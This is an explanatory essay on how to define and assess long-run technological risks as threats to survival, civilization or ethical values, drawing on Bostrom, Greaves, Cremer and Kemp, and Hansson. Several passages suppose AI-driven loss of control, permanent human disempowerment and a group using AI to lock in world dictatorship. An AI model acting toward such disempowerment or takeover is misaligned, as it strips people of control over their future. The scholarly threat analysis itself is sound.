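# Assessing long-run risks from technology as threats to survival, to civilization and to ethical values

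## Survival, civilizational and ethical descriptions of technological risk

A long-run risk from technology is the possibility that something people build, or the way they use it, does harm that lasts for many generations or permanently. Common examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules. Philosophers, physicists, engineers and disaster researchers study such risks, but not always with the same loss in mind. Some ask whether a technology could kill everyone (a survival framing). Others worry that large societies could lose the institutions, knowledge and production they depend on, or that people could lose control of them (a civilizational framing). Others ask whether the outcome would be wrong, or the future nearly worthless, even if people and their institutions survived intact (an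 ethical framing).

### One technology, three questions

AI is a useful example because writers have described its risks in all three ways. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish outcomes that people tend to conflate when they talk of "eliminating humanity". Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilization's direction and no realistic way of regaining that influence.

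The survival framing concerns extinction. The civilizational framing covers both collapse and disempowerment, in which society fails or slips out of people's hands and does not recover. Explaining why a populous, prosperous but disempowered world would be a catastrophe raises an ethical question. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the answer requires normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. An ethical framing starts from such judgments. On this framing, an AI-run society in which nobody had died and every ministry still worked could still be a catastrophe, for example because it rested on a grave injustice or had lost most of what made life worth living.

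Ethical descriptions can also concern people alive today. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how organisations portray AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) portrays it mainly as a threat to human existence. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts equity and the distribution of power first, rather than fearing AI as an existential threat or celebrating it as a source of growth. The two institutes could agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about what the danger is.

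Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that worldwide disruption does not imply collapse, and collapse does not imply extinction. Likewise, a good argument that some people would survive an AI disaster does not show that they could rebuild, or that the world they rebuilt would be decent.

The three-part division is a way of sorting the literature, not a standard taxonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm arises: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under that scheme, an AI-assisted biological weapon counts as malicious use whether it kills a thousand people or everyone. Loss of control over AI systems is classed under malfunctions and the erosion of human autonomy under systemic risks, although both could end in disempowerment. The survival,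 civilizational and ethical framings also overlap, since extinction would end civilization and most people would think it a terrible wrong.

The word "existential" makes the overlap harder to see because writers use it for all three kinds of description. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, quote the philosopher Adrian Currie, who describes an existential risk as a threat to the existence of something, which could be the species or crucial aspects of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, the best known of several, also includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and identifying that potential requires some view of what is valuable. Beard and Torres even cite a single book, the cosmologist Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003), under two subtitles, one asking whether the human race will survive the century and the other whether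 civilization will.

### Hazard, probability and severity

The terms "hazard", "risk" and "threat" come from safety engineering, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that people who write about AI often use them interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. For example, storing flammable solvent is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely the solvent is to catch fire and what would burn with it.

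A description of a risk needs a scenario as well as a probability and a severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses a triplet from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, which covers what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The scenario matters because a probability always belongs to a specified event. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) gives the example of an electrical system, where someone can know the probability of a power failure without knowing the probability of a fire or an electrocution. By the same reasoning, "a 5% risk from nanotechnology" means little unless the event is specified.

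The severity of a risk depends on how it is framed. Counting deaths works fairly well for assessing threats to survival but can be misleading for threats to civilization. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of enormous mortality could still have a viable route to recovery. Ethical descriptions may not fit this scheme at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person with throwing one without first checking who is below. The two acts differ morally because of what the thrower intended and who imposed a danger on whom, and this difference does not obviously show up in any calculation of probabilities.

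Probability has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the frequency-based sense, it is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. Engineers can give such a figure for a valve with decades of well-documented service. In the subjective, or Bayesian, sense, it is how strongly someone believes that something will happen, and that person revises it as evidence comes in. There is no series of human extinctions to count, so any single figure for the probability that a new technology will cause extinction depends heavily on judgment.

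*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts. The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, where "catastrophic" was the highest of five severity levels. According to a note to the figures, they summarise expert belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. A reader who treated the 10% like an engineer's failure rate for a valve would badly overrate the evidence behind it. The same is true of Rees's estimate that civilization has perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, though it drew a good deal of attention to the subject.

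### Expected value

Risk analysts often fold probability and severity into one number. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes are x₁, x₂ and x₃, with probabilities p and values v, then:

expected value = p(x₁)·v(x₁) + p(x₂)·v(x₂) + p(x₃)·v(x₃)

Suppose that one factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The first has 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 expected deaths and the second has 0.00001 × 50 = 0.0005, so by this measure the second is half as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these odds to illustrate an objection to counting all deaths equally and maximising expected value. Many people would rather accept the more likely single death than run any chance of a large disaster, and the rule forbids that preference even though it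 seems morally reasonable.

For extinction, the same arithmetic points strongly in the opposite direction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, counting only people now alive. Whether to include people who would otherwise have been born is an ethical question, and including them can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

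All of this assumes that there are probabilities to multiply. Decision theorists say that a choice is made "under risk" when the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when the probabilities are missing or too vague. Strictly, only choices about dice, coins and similar textbook examples are made under risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who treat a practical problem as one of risk are choosing to simplify it, which is often useful.

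Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses nanotechnology to illustrate what he calls great uncertainty. People facing it may lack not only probabilities but also knowledge of what their options are, what consequences could follow, which experts to trust, or how they ought to value the results. Critics of nanotechnology feared that people would use implanted nanodevices to control one another, or that self-replicating nanosystems would eventually replace the human race. Nobody knew whether anyone could build these things, or what they would look like. Past inventions were a poor guide because these resembled none of them, and because markets, politics and social convention shape what people do with an invention.

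Hansson applies the same test to the optimistic predictions. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy, devices that would clear blocked arteries, and the revival of people frozen by cryonics companies. These predictions were just as uncertain as the fears, and each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's forecasts more readily than in its own. In Hansson's view, conventional risk analysis, which estimates the odds of events such as a reactor accident or a cancer, had little to offer here, and the alternative was to examine the arguments. Many were mere possibility arguments, which go directly from what a technology could cause to what people should do about it.

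A committed Bayesian would dispute part of this. As Beard and Torres describe the Bayesian view, a person can assign a probability to any outcome, however little information they have, but should never assign zero, because no later evidence could then change their mind. A Bayesian can therefore assign a probability to self-replicating nanosystems. Doing so has some use, because people can compare and correct a number in a way they cannot with the phrase "a real possibility". But it adds no knowledge about the device, and nobody can assign a specific probability to a consequence that nobody has thought of. Uncertainty about values is a separate problem, because a better forecast of what nanotechnology will do would not settle how to weigh longer lives against a loss of privacy.

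### How the study of existential risk came to use all three

Scientists began to worry seriously about human-made global catastrophe after 1945, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, and they sort the work up to 2020 into three waves.

The first wave was transhumanist. Earlier writers had mostly asked about extinction or collapse, whereas Bostrom asked about anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential. His view of that potential drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and on a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being and so treats creating more happy people as good in itself. One of his categories of existential risk, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life continues but never develops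 into something posthuman. Someone without transhumanist values might not consider such a future a catastrophe, since people would still be alive and cities still running. The first wave's methods were closer to engineering. Researchers traced the chain of events from a single trigger, such as an engineered pandemic, to the disaster, and looked for points where it could be interrupted.

The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It dropped the commitment to transhumanism and made longtermism central. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then and their lives matter as much as present ones. The potential number of future people gives the view its force. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated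 that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. The argument also requires that people today can improve the far future, and longtermists commonly answer that preventing extinction is the clearest way to do so. The second wave adopted expected value and subjective probability as its standard tools.

The third wave of work grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers doubt that a single trigger explains much, and they study how vulnerable societies are as well as what might hit them. For instance, how many people starve after a supervolcanic eruption depends on how well agriculture copes with dimmer sunlight. Third-wave researchers also hold more varied ethical views than earlier ones. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann, whom Beard and Torres discuss at length, holds that an existential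 catastrophe is bad because it harms living people, not because it prevents a valuable future. On her view, extinction is not much worse morally than a very large disaster, and slow problems such as soil erosion deserve far more attention than the field had given them.

Beard and Torres stress that the waves are not social groups, that later waves did not replace earlier ones, and that many scholars have moved between them. They also place themselves in the third wave, which may affect how they describe the other two. Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, acknowledges that others tell this history differently, and lists Bayesian reasoning among the shared assumptions of the first wave, whereas the joint chapter treats it as characteristic of the second. The waves do not match the framings neatly. All three waves include people who fear extinction, and they differ more over why it would be bad and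 which other outcomes to fear.

### The order of an assessment

Safety engineers start by settling what system they are looking at and in what setting. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the usual practice, they then identify hazards, assess and control the risks, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and write the reasoning down as an argument that others can check. A long-run threat calls for a similar order, with more work at the start because the outcome itself is in dispute:

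1. Define the outcome: extinction, a collapse without recovery, a loss of control, or a particular wrong or loss of value.
2. Decide whether the scenario is specific and credible enough to deserve a full assessment.
3. Test it with evidence that fits the outcome. An extinction claim needs a reason why nobody would survive, a collapse claim a reason why survivors could not rebuild, and an ethical claim a defence of the values it relies on.
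4. Rank the threat against others, and rank the things people could do about it.
5. Choose a course of action, usually with some of the evidence still missing.

Assessors often have to go back a step, because a scenario that looked like extinction may turn out to support only a claim about collapse. Skipping the first step, defining the outcome, does more damage. Someone who ranks threats without doing this first can easily compare one technology's probability of killing everyone with another's probability of wrecking the world economy, and conclude that the second is the greater danger because its probability is higher.

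## Defining the outcome to be assessed

Bostrom's definitions of existential risk are the most cited, and later writers have mostly refined them or argued with them.

### Bostrom's grid and his four classes of failure

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope, which is the size of the group at risk, and intensity, which is how badly each member would be harmed. Intensity has two levels. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of living with it. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can no longer live the sort of life they want.

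| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |

A harm can be terminal without being fatal, as a life sentence in prison is for the prisoner. A horrifying event can also be endurable for humanity. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. Humanity could eventually recover from it, although the groups it persecuted might not. The same event can therefore fall into two categories, depending on whose loss the assessor considers.

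The grid left duration implicit. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) added two wider scopes, one for harms that affect many generations and one for harms that affect all or almost all future generations. An existential risk then had to have the widest scope and "crushing" severity, meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. The paper defines such a risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

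He divided existential risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets there. Civilization might collapse for good, level off, or collapse and recover again and again.
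- In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a wealthy world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials.

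Bostrom calls the first two classes purely descriptive and the last two normative. An observer could check whether humanity had reached technological maturity without deciding whether maturity was good, but calling the failure to reach it a catastrophe assumes that it is worth a great deal. Bostrom values maturity because a mature civilization could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He does not claim that every existential catastrophe is bad all things considered, since one might prevent a worse one.

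### Defining catastrophe by extinction

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares four ways to define the term, starting with extinction. "The extinction of the human species" needs several changes. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also need not be a disaster if people slowly evolved into another species, or settled other planets and left the Earth empty. Greaves arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Bostrom's definition omits "sentient", so he has to classify unconscious machine successors as a flawed realization rather than an extinction.

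People can apply this definition without agreeing on what makes a future good, but most people who study these risks find it too narrow. It leaves out a nuclear war that reduces survivors to subsistence forever, a totalitarian regime that never ends, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can feed.

Greaves's other definitions include such cases because they cover any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Some views in population ethics (the study of how to value the existence and number of people) imply that it is not, and some people think animals would be better off without humans. Someone who holds such a view would need another benchmark.

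### Loss of actual value

The second approach defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as the difference in value between the future going ahead and everyone dying at once without pain. Permanent tyranny now counts if it destroys enough of that value.

Nobody can be sure at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. Suppose a totalitarian group uses AI to take over the world, and its rule looks permanent. A commentator would naturally call this an existential catastrophe the next day, but would turn out to be wrong if the regime fell after twenty years. Assessors can still use the definition, because a high chance that such a takeover would be permanent is enough to make it an existential risk.

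Small acts with huge, unforeseeable effects raise a stranger problem. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road. The delay changes which people later come into existence, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under the definition, helping the person across the road was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this conclusion is odd but perhaps harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the takeover, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so the conclusion is no reason to stop helping people across roads.

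Counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami, would exclude both the road-crossing and the central cases, because most of the loss from an extinction or a takeover lies in the centuries that follow. One could instead require the loss to be reasonably predictable. Greaves observes that a definition with this requirement is already close to one based on expected value.

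### Loss of expected value

On the third approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it greatly reduces the expected value of humanity's future, judged by the probabilities that the available evidence supports. In simplified form, the test is:

EV(before) − EV(given the event) > α × [EV(before) − EV(given immediate extinction)]

Here EV is the expected value of the future and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%.

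To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose that the expected value of the future is 100 and that of immediate extinction is 0. A permanent tyranny would leave a future worth 5, and a tyranny that fell would leave one worth 95. If the evidence makes it 99% likely that a new regime is permanent, the expected value drops to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 95 = 5.9. The loss is 94.1, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. If permanence is only 80% likely, the expected value drops to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 23. The loss is then 77, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

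This approach deals with both earlier problems. The commentator can call the takeover a catastrophe immediately, and will not have been wrong if the regime later falls. Greaves would describe the fall as an existential "eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value about as much as a catastrophe lowers it. The road-crossing no longer counts as a catastrophe, because nothing in the evidence made it look dangerous.

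But if an existential catastrophe is a large drop in the expected value of the future, whether an event counts as one depends on what people know. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI has made a world dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If the others learn that it is permanent, the expected value of the future falls sharply given their new evidence, so the discovery itself seems to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's solution is to judge the discovery by its effects rather than by what people learn from it, since learning that a dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent. Catastrophes that everyone already knows about raise a similar problem, because they are already included in current probabilities and so cause no further drop in expected value. One answer is to judge each event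 by the evidence available before it happened.

Greaves leans towards using evidence, but she also considers objective chances, the kind President Kennedy meant when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Using objective chances avoids the puzzles about knowledge but requires deciding which theory, from chemistry to political science, supplies them.

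Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, it would cover a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people, all of whom die by 2200. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, even though life then returned to normal. Greaves regards the case as unrealistic and thinks the condition helps focus attention on dangers that people actually face.

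### Loss of potential

Most writers define existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and treats it as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. The word "potential" conveys that some losses permanently close off the future, but it needs an exact meaning.

Humanity's potential could mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so on this reading no potential has been lost. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity took the best possible course from now on. This reading excludes many of the cases that worry people most, since a permanent tyranny is a catastrophe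 because people will not take the best course. Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory reading makes potential the same as expected value, and that it is less confusing to say "expected value".

Her argument implies that assessors should treat a claim that some event would "destroy humanity's potential" as incomplete until its author has said how likely recovery would be, and on what evidence.

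### Death tolls and long-term trajectories

Definitions of global catastrophe avoid most of these puzzles by counting deaths. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, report that the definitions vary but tend to require a significant worldwide loss of life, such as 10% of all people, and that most include major past disasters such as the Black Death. With eight billion people alive, 10% means 800 million deaths, far more than any event in living memory has caused. Bostrom points out that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century.

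This 10% threshold concerns deaths, which demographers can count, whereas Greaves's α concerns the fraction of the future's expected value that has been lost, which nobody can observe. But a death toll doesn't reflect whether humanity recovers, and it leaves out tyranny imposed without killing. The threshold also groups very different disasters together. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends a history that might continue for another billion years.

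Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can yet separate existential catastrophes from other global ones. They say it is one of the great unanswered questions of history whether a single disaster could permanently change humanity's course. If they are right, an assessor may be able to defend an estimate of a pandemic's death toll without being able to say whether civilization would recover.

Another approach is to describe the path that civilization takes over a very long time. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, summarises work by its director Seth Baum and co-authors that distinguishes four types of trajectory. Civilization stays about the same in a status quo trajectory, collapses in a catastrophe trajectory, is fundamentally changed by radical technology in a technological transformation trajectory, and expands into space in an astronomical trajectory. A trajectory's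 type does not determine whether it is good or bad. Bostrom's definition, by contrast, treats a permanent status quo as a form of stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe.

### Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki keep their three endpoints separate instead of placing them on a single scale of value, and they define each one strictly. A population that can no longer have children does not yet count as extinct. Even centuries without recovery would not prove that a collapse was irreversible, and a recovery need not restore anything like the present civilization. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough for permanent disempowerment, though people could be disempowered and still hold formal authority.

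A low chance of avoiding one of these endpoints is also different from having reached it. If the survivors of a collapse have a 5% chance of rebuilding, the collapse is probably irreversible, but they still recover in a few of the possible futures.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate existential outcomes that follow a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that happen without one:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

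Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. With invented figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of then avoiding every endpoint give a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2) of reaching at least one endpoint through catastrophe. If there is also a 3% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 5%. An assessor who considers only disasters in effect sets that 3% to zero. The assessor also cannot simply add up the chances of the three endpoints, because one future can contain more than one of them.

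### Five cases

The table applies the main definitions to five outcomes. It assumes that the future would otherwise have been good, that extinction in the first case is sudden and leaves no successors, and that civilization recovers fully in the second. "Best possible future" is the literal reading of lost potential. The table omits the other two readings that Greaves considers, because one matches expected value and she rejects the other.

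| Definition | Extinction | 99% die, then recovery | A billion years of equitable low-technology life | Permanent global tyranny | Replacement by artificial successors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life | Yes | No | Not during the billion years | No | Only if the successors lack intelligence or sentience |
| Bostrom's four classes of failure | Yes | No | Yes, as stagnation | Yes, as stagnation or flawed realization | Only if the successors' future is badly flawed |
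| Loss of actual value | Yes | No | Depends on the value of the futures given up | Yes, if little of value remains | Depends on the successors' lives |
| Loss of expected value | Yes | Depends on how likely recovery looked | Depends on the value and likelihood of the futures given up | Yes, if it looked likely to last | Depends on what the evidence suggested about the successors |
| Loss of the best possible future | Yes | No | Only if a much better future becomes impossible | Not while any escape is possible | Only if a much better future becomes impossible |
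| Three endpoints | Yes | No | Depends on what counts as a viable civilization | Depends on whether the rulers' influence counts as humanity's | Yes, if no humans survive |
| 10% of people killed | Yes | Yes | No, unless the transition kills them | No, unless the regime kills them | Only if people die in the replacement |

The definitions agree only about extinction. A war that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, and if they rebuilt, most of the definitions would not class the war as existential. The definition based on expected value would still class it as existential if recovery had looked hopeless at the time.

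People disagree about the low-technology future because they compare it with different alternatives. A population of a billion on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life in total. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years, 10¹⁶ times as many. Staying on Earth could therefore lose nearly all the possible value for someone who adds up the value of all possible lives, while someone who sees no loss when people are never born could consider the same billion years a great success.

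The tyranny shows a gap in the idea of human influence. Because the tyrants are human, humanity has not obviously lost control of its civilization, even though nearly everyone has. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure of agency does not settle how influence is shared among people, so an assessor who uses it has to settle that separately.

Whether replacement by artificial successors would be a catastrophe depends on whether the assessor cares about *Homo sapiens* or about the qualities that make human lives valuable. Sienicki and Sienicki count the end of the species as existential because they assume that humanity's prospects would end with it, and they accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. Greaves adds that machines with no feelings of their own might still create large numbers of other beings with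 very good lives, in which case even unconscious successors need not be a catastrophe.

### Whose values are in the definition?

Cremer and Kemp object that the most influential definitions rest on a particular moral outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Their example is the low-technology future, which Bostrom's definition puts in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They expect many people to find that implausible. The classification matters in practice because Bostrom's maxipok rule gives priority to avoiding anything in the category.

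The objection is largely fair to Bostrom, who says that stagnation is "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. His earlier paper shows that what counts as an existential disaster depends heavily on the values assumed. He remarks there that if "desirable" means desirable for people alive today, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world in eighty years could be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now living would have died before then.

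Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the outlook is rare is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey covered what the public wants from the far future. Cremer and Kemp say that more research of that kind is needed, and that a view's popularity does not show whether it is right.

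Cremer and Kemp also criticize more abstract definitions. Ord leaves "potential" undefined and proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what it consists of. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid certain futures, such as extinction, but expect much less agreement beyond that. They also object that words like "drastic" don't specify how large a loss must be, or how likely it must be to be permanent, so two assessors could not reliably reach the same result.

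Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields. Two would be mainly scientific, one on what contributes to global catastrophes and one on what contributes to human extinction. The other two would be mainly philosophical. "Extinction ethics" would cover how good or bad extinction would be, and "existential ethics" would cover the merits of different kinds of society. The division would help prevent a mistake that Cremer and Kemp find repeatedly in the media, which have reported Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential catastrophe as his estimate for extinction.

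Greaves's discussion of purely descriptive definitions offers a reply to Cremer and Kemp, although she does not present it as one. People study existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, and a value-free definition may miss what makes them matter. The only purely descriptive definition she finds in the literature is premature extinction, which omits permanent tyranny. She also doubts that removing values from a definition makes disagreements easier to handle, because people who agreed on which events were existential catastrophes would still disagree about how bad those events were.

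In practice the two positions are fairly close. Greaves suggests using the evaluative idea to decide which events deserve attention, then analysing those events, such as lock-in through AI, in more neutral terms. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always involve some values, and that nobody can identify a dystopia without deciding what is morally valuable. The separation they propose works best for extinction, where a biologist and a philosopher can work independently. For a tyranny, the assessor has to make a value judgment to choose the case, and can then describe it in terms that people with other values could check.

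### A checklist for the outcome

An assessor can answer four questions in writing before collecting any evidence. In the examples, the threat is a takeover by a small group using AI.

- Who is affected? The assessor should say whether "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, everyone alive today, all future people or any intelligent successors, and whether a loss to most people counts if a few gain. Here it might be everyone outside the ruling group, now and in future generations.
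- What is lost? It could be lives, the capacity to run a civilization, influence over its direction, or the value of the future. In this case it is the ability to remove or overrule the group. If the assessor is measuring lost value, the answer should also include the moral view behind the measurement and how large a loss is enough.
- For how long? "Permanently" and "for at least a century" are different claims and need different evidence. A takeover that lasted a decade would be a disaster, but it would not meet any of the definitions that require permanence.
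- Is it reversible? The assessor should name the ways back that would have to fail, such as a revolt, a split among the rulers or outside help, and say whether a 1% chance of escape still counts as irreversible.

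## Deciding whether a possible catastrophe needs assessment

Anyone can think up a new catastrophe in a minute, but a full assessment can take specialists months, so most scenarios will never get one. Choosing which to drop is difficult because a scenario may sound absurd only for being unprecedented.

### Arguments from mere possibility

The mere possibility arguments that Hansson found in the nanotechnology debate come in two versions. The negative version is that A can lead to B and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. If A is the development of nanotechnology, B might be a new means of mind control. In the positive version, B is a benefit, such as the artery-clearing devices, and the conclusion is that people should develop nanotechnology.

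The mere possibility of harm is sometimes reason enough to act. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he would be wise to listen, since he loses nothing by doing so. A proposal to stop research on nanodevices that would carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use, is different. The devices might also cure diseases better than current treatments do, so stopping the research could lead to deaths.

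People can construct any number of such arguments, because small actions can have large and unpredictable effects. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some chain of events, but so might deciding not to build it. Anyone who accepted every argument of this kind would have to reject every option.

Public debate covers a small sample of the possibilities that people could raise. Hansson (2020), in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, warns that the sample may also be biased. If well-funded or passionate people campaign on only one side, all the possibilities under debate can seem to support the same conclusion.

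Sometimes a speaker can say how often a harm occurs instead of only that it is possible. A smoker who is told that cigarettes can kill might answer that newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. The fact that about half of smokers die early because they smoke is a much stronger argument. Nobody has a comparable figure for self-replicating nanosystems, so Hansson devised two tests that work without one.

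### Alternative effects and alternative causes

In the test of alternative effects, the assessor looks for an opposite effect of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important. Brain implants might let one person control another's behaviour, but they might also let disabled people move and feel again. Critics of nanotechnology worried that armies would attack with flying robots the size of insects. Armies could also use the robots to gather intelligence, and if states that know more about each other are less likely to fight, the robots might prevent a war. Critics can reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and defenders can respond that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson does not decide which side is right. The exchange is useful because it reveals each side's assumptions, including the critics' belief that better weapons make war more likely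 or more destructive.

A successful counterargument defeats the original argument without proving the opposite conclusion. If the good and bad effects are equally plausible and equally important, nobody has yet given a reason either to build the robots or to ban them.

Claims about extinction are harder to offset in this way. Better medicine matters less than the death of everyone, so the defender would need a possible benefit of similar size, such as protection against another threat to human survival.

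The test of alternative causes checks whether giving up the technology would make any difference. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Hansson replies that any useful new technology is likely to create such a gap, including whichever one was funded instead of nanotechnology. Similar divides already exist in sanitation, food and medicine. Unequal access may be a good reason for concern about new technology in general, but it is not a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. Arguments from possible benefits can fail the same test. Nanotechnology might make desalination cheap, but so might biotechnology, and until someone outlines a credible design, this possibility supports only research in general.

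This test is easy to misuse. Suppose three technologies could each give a small group the means to start a global catastrophe. Defenders of each could say that the other two make a catastrophe possible anyway. But the test rules out an argument against a technology only when the outcome is just as plausible without the technology as with it. A world with all three would be more dangerous than a world with two, so the test doesn't rule out the argument against any of them.

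### The five-step procedure

By 2011 Hansson had made the two tests part of a longer procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Ask scientists to evaluate them, which will make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the tests of alternative effects and alternative causes.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are, considering how novel the danger is, whether its effects have limits in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems.
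5. Use hypothetical retrospection, described below, to find a course of action that people could still defend afterwards.

Scientists can sometimes evaluate a possible catastrophe quickly. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned about polywater, a supposed polymeric form of water that might convert all the natural water on Earth and so destroy all life. The substance was chemically implausible, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. Hansson points out that if laboratories had obeyed the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the original experiments, and people might still believe in polywater. A similar fear was that a new particle accelerator could create matter that would absorb every atom of the planet. Physicists dismissed it because particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly hit the Earth.

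Scientists do not have to prove that a danger is impossible. Hansson's example is the claim that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism. Studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. A link is still logically possible, but so is a link between autism and strawberry ice cream. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no rates to compare, so the decision to assess it depends much more on whether anyone can describe a plausible mechanism.

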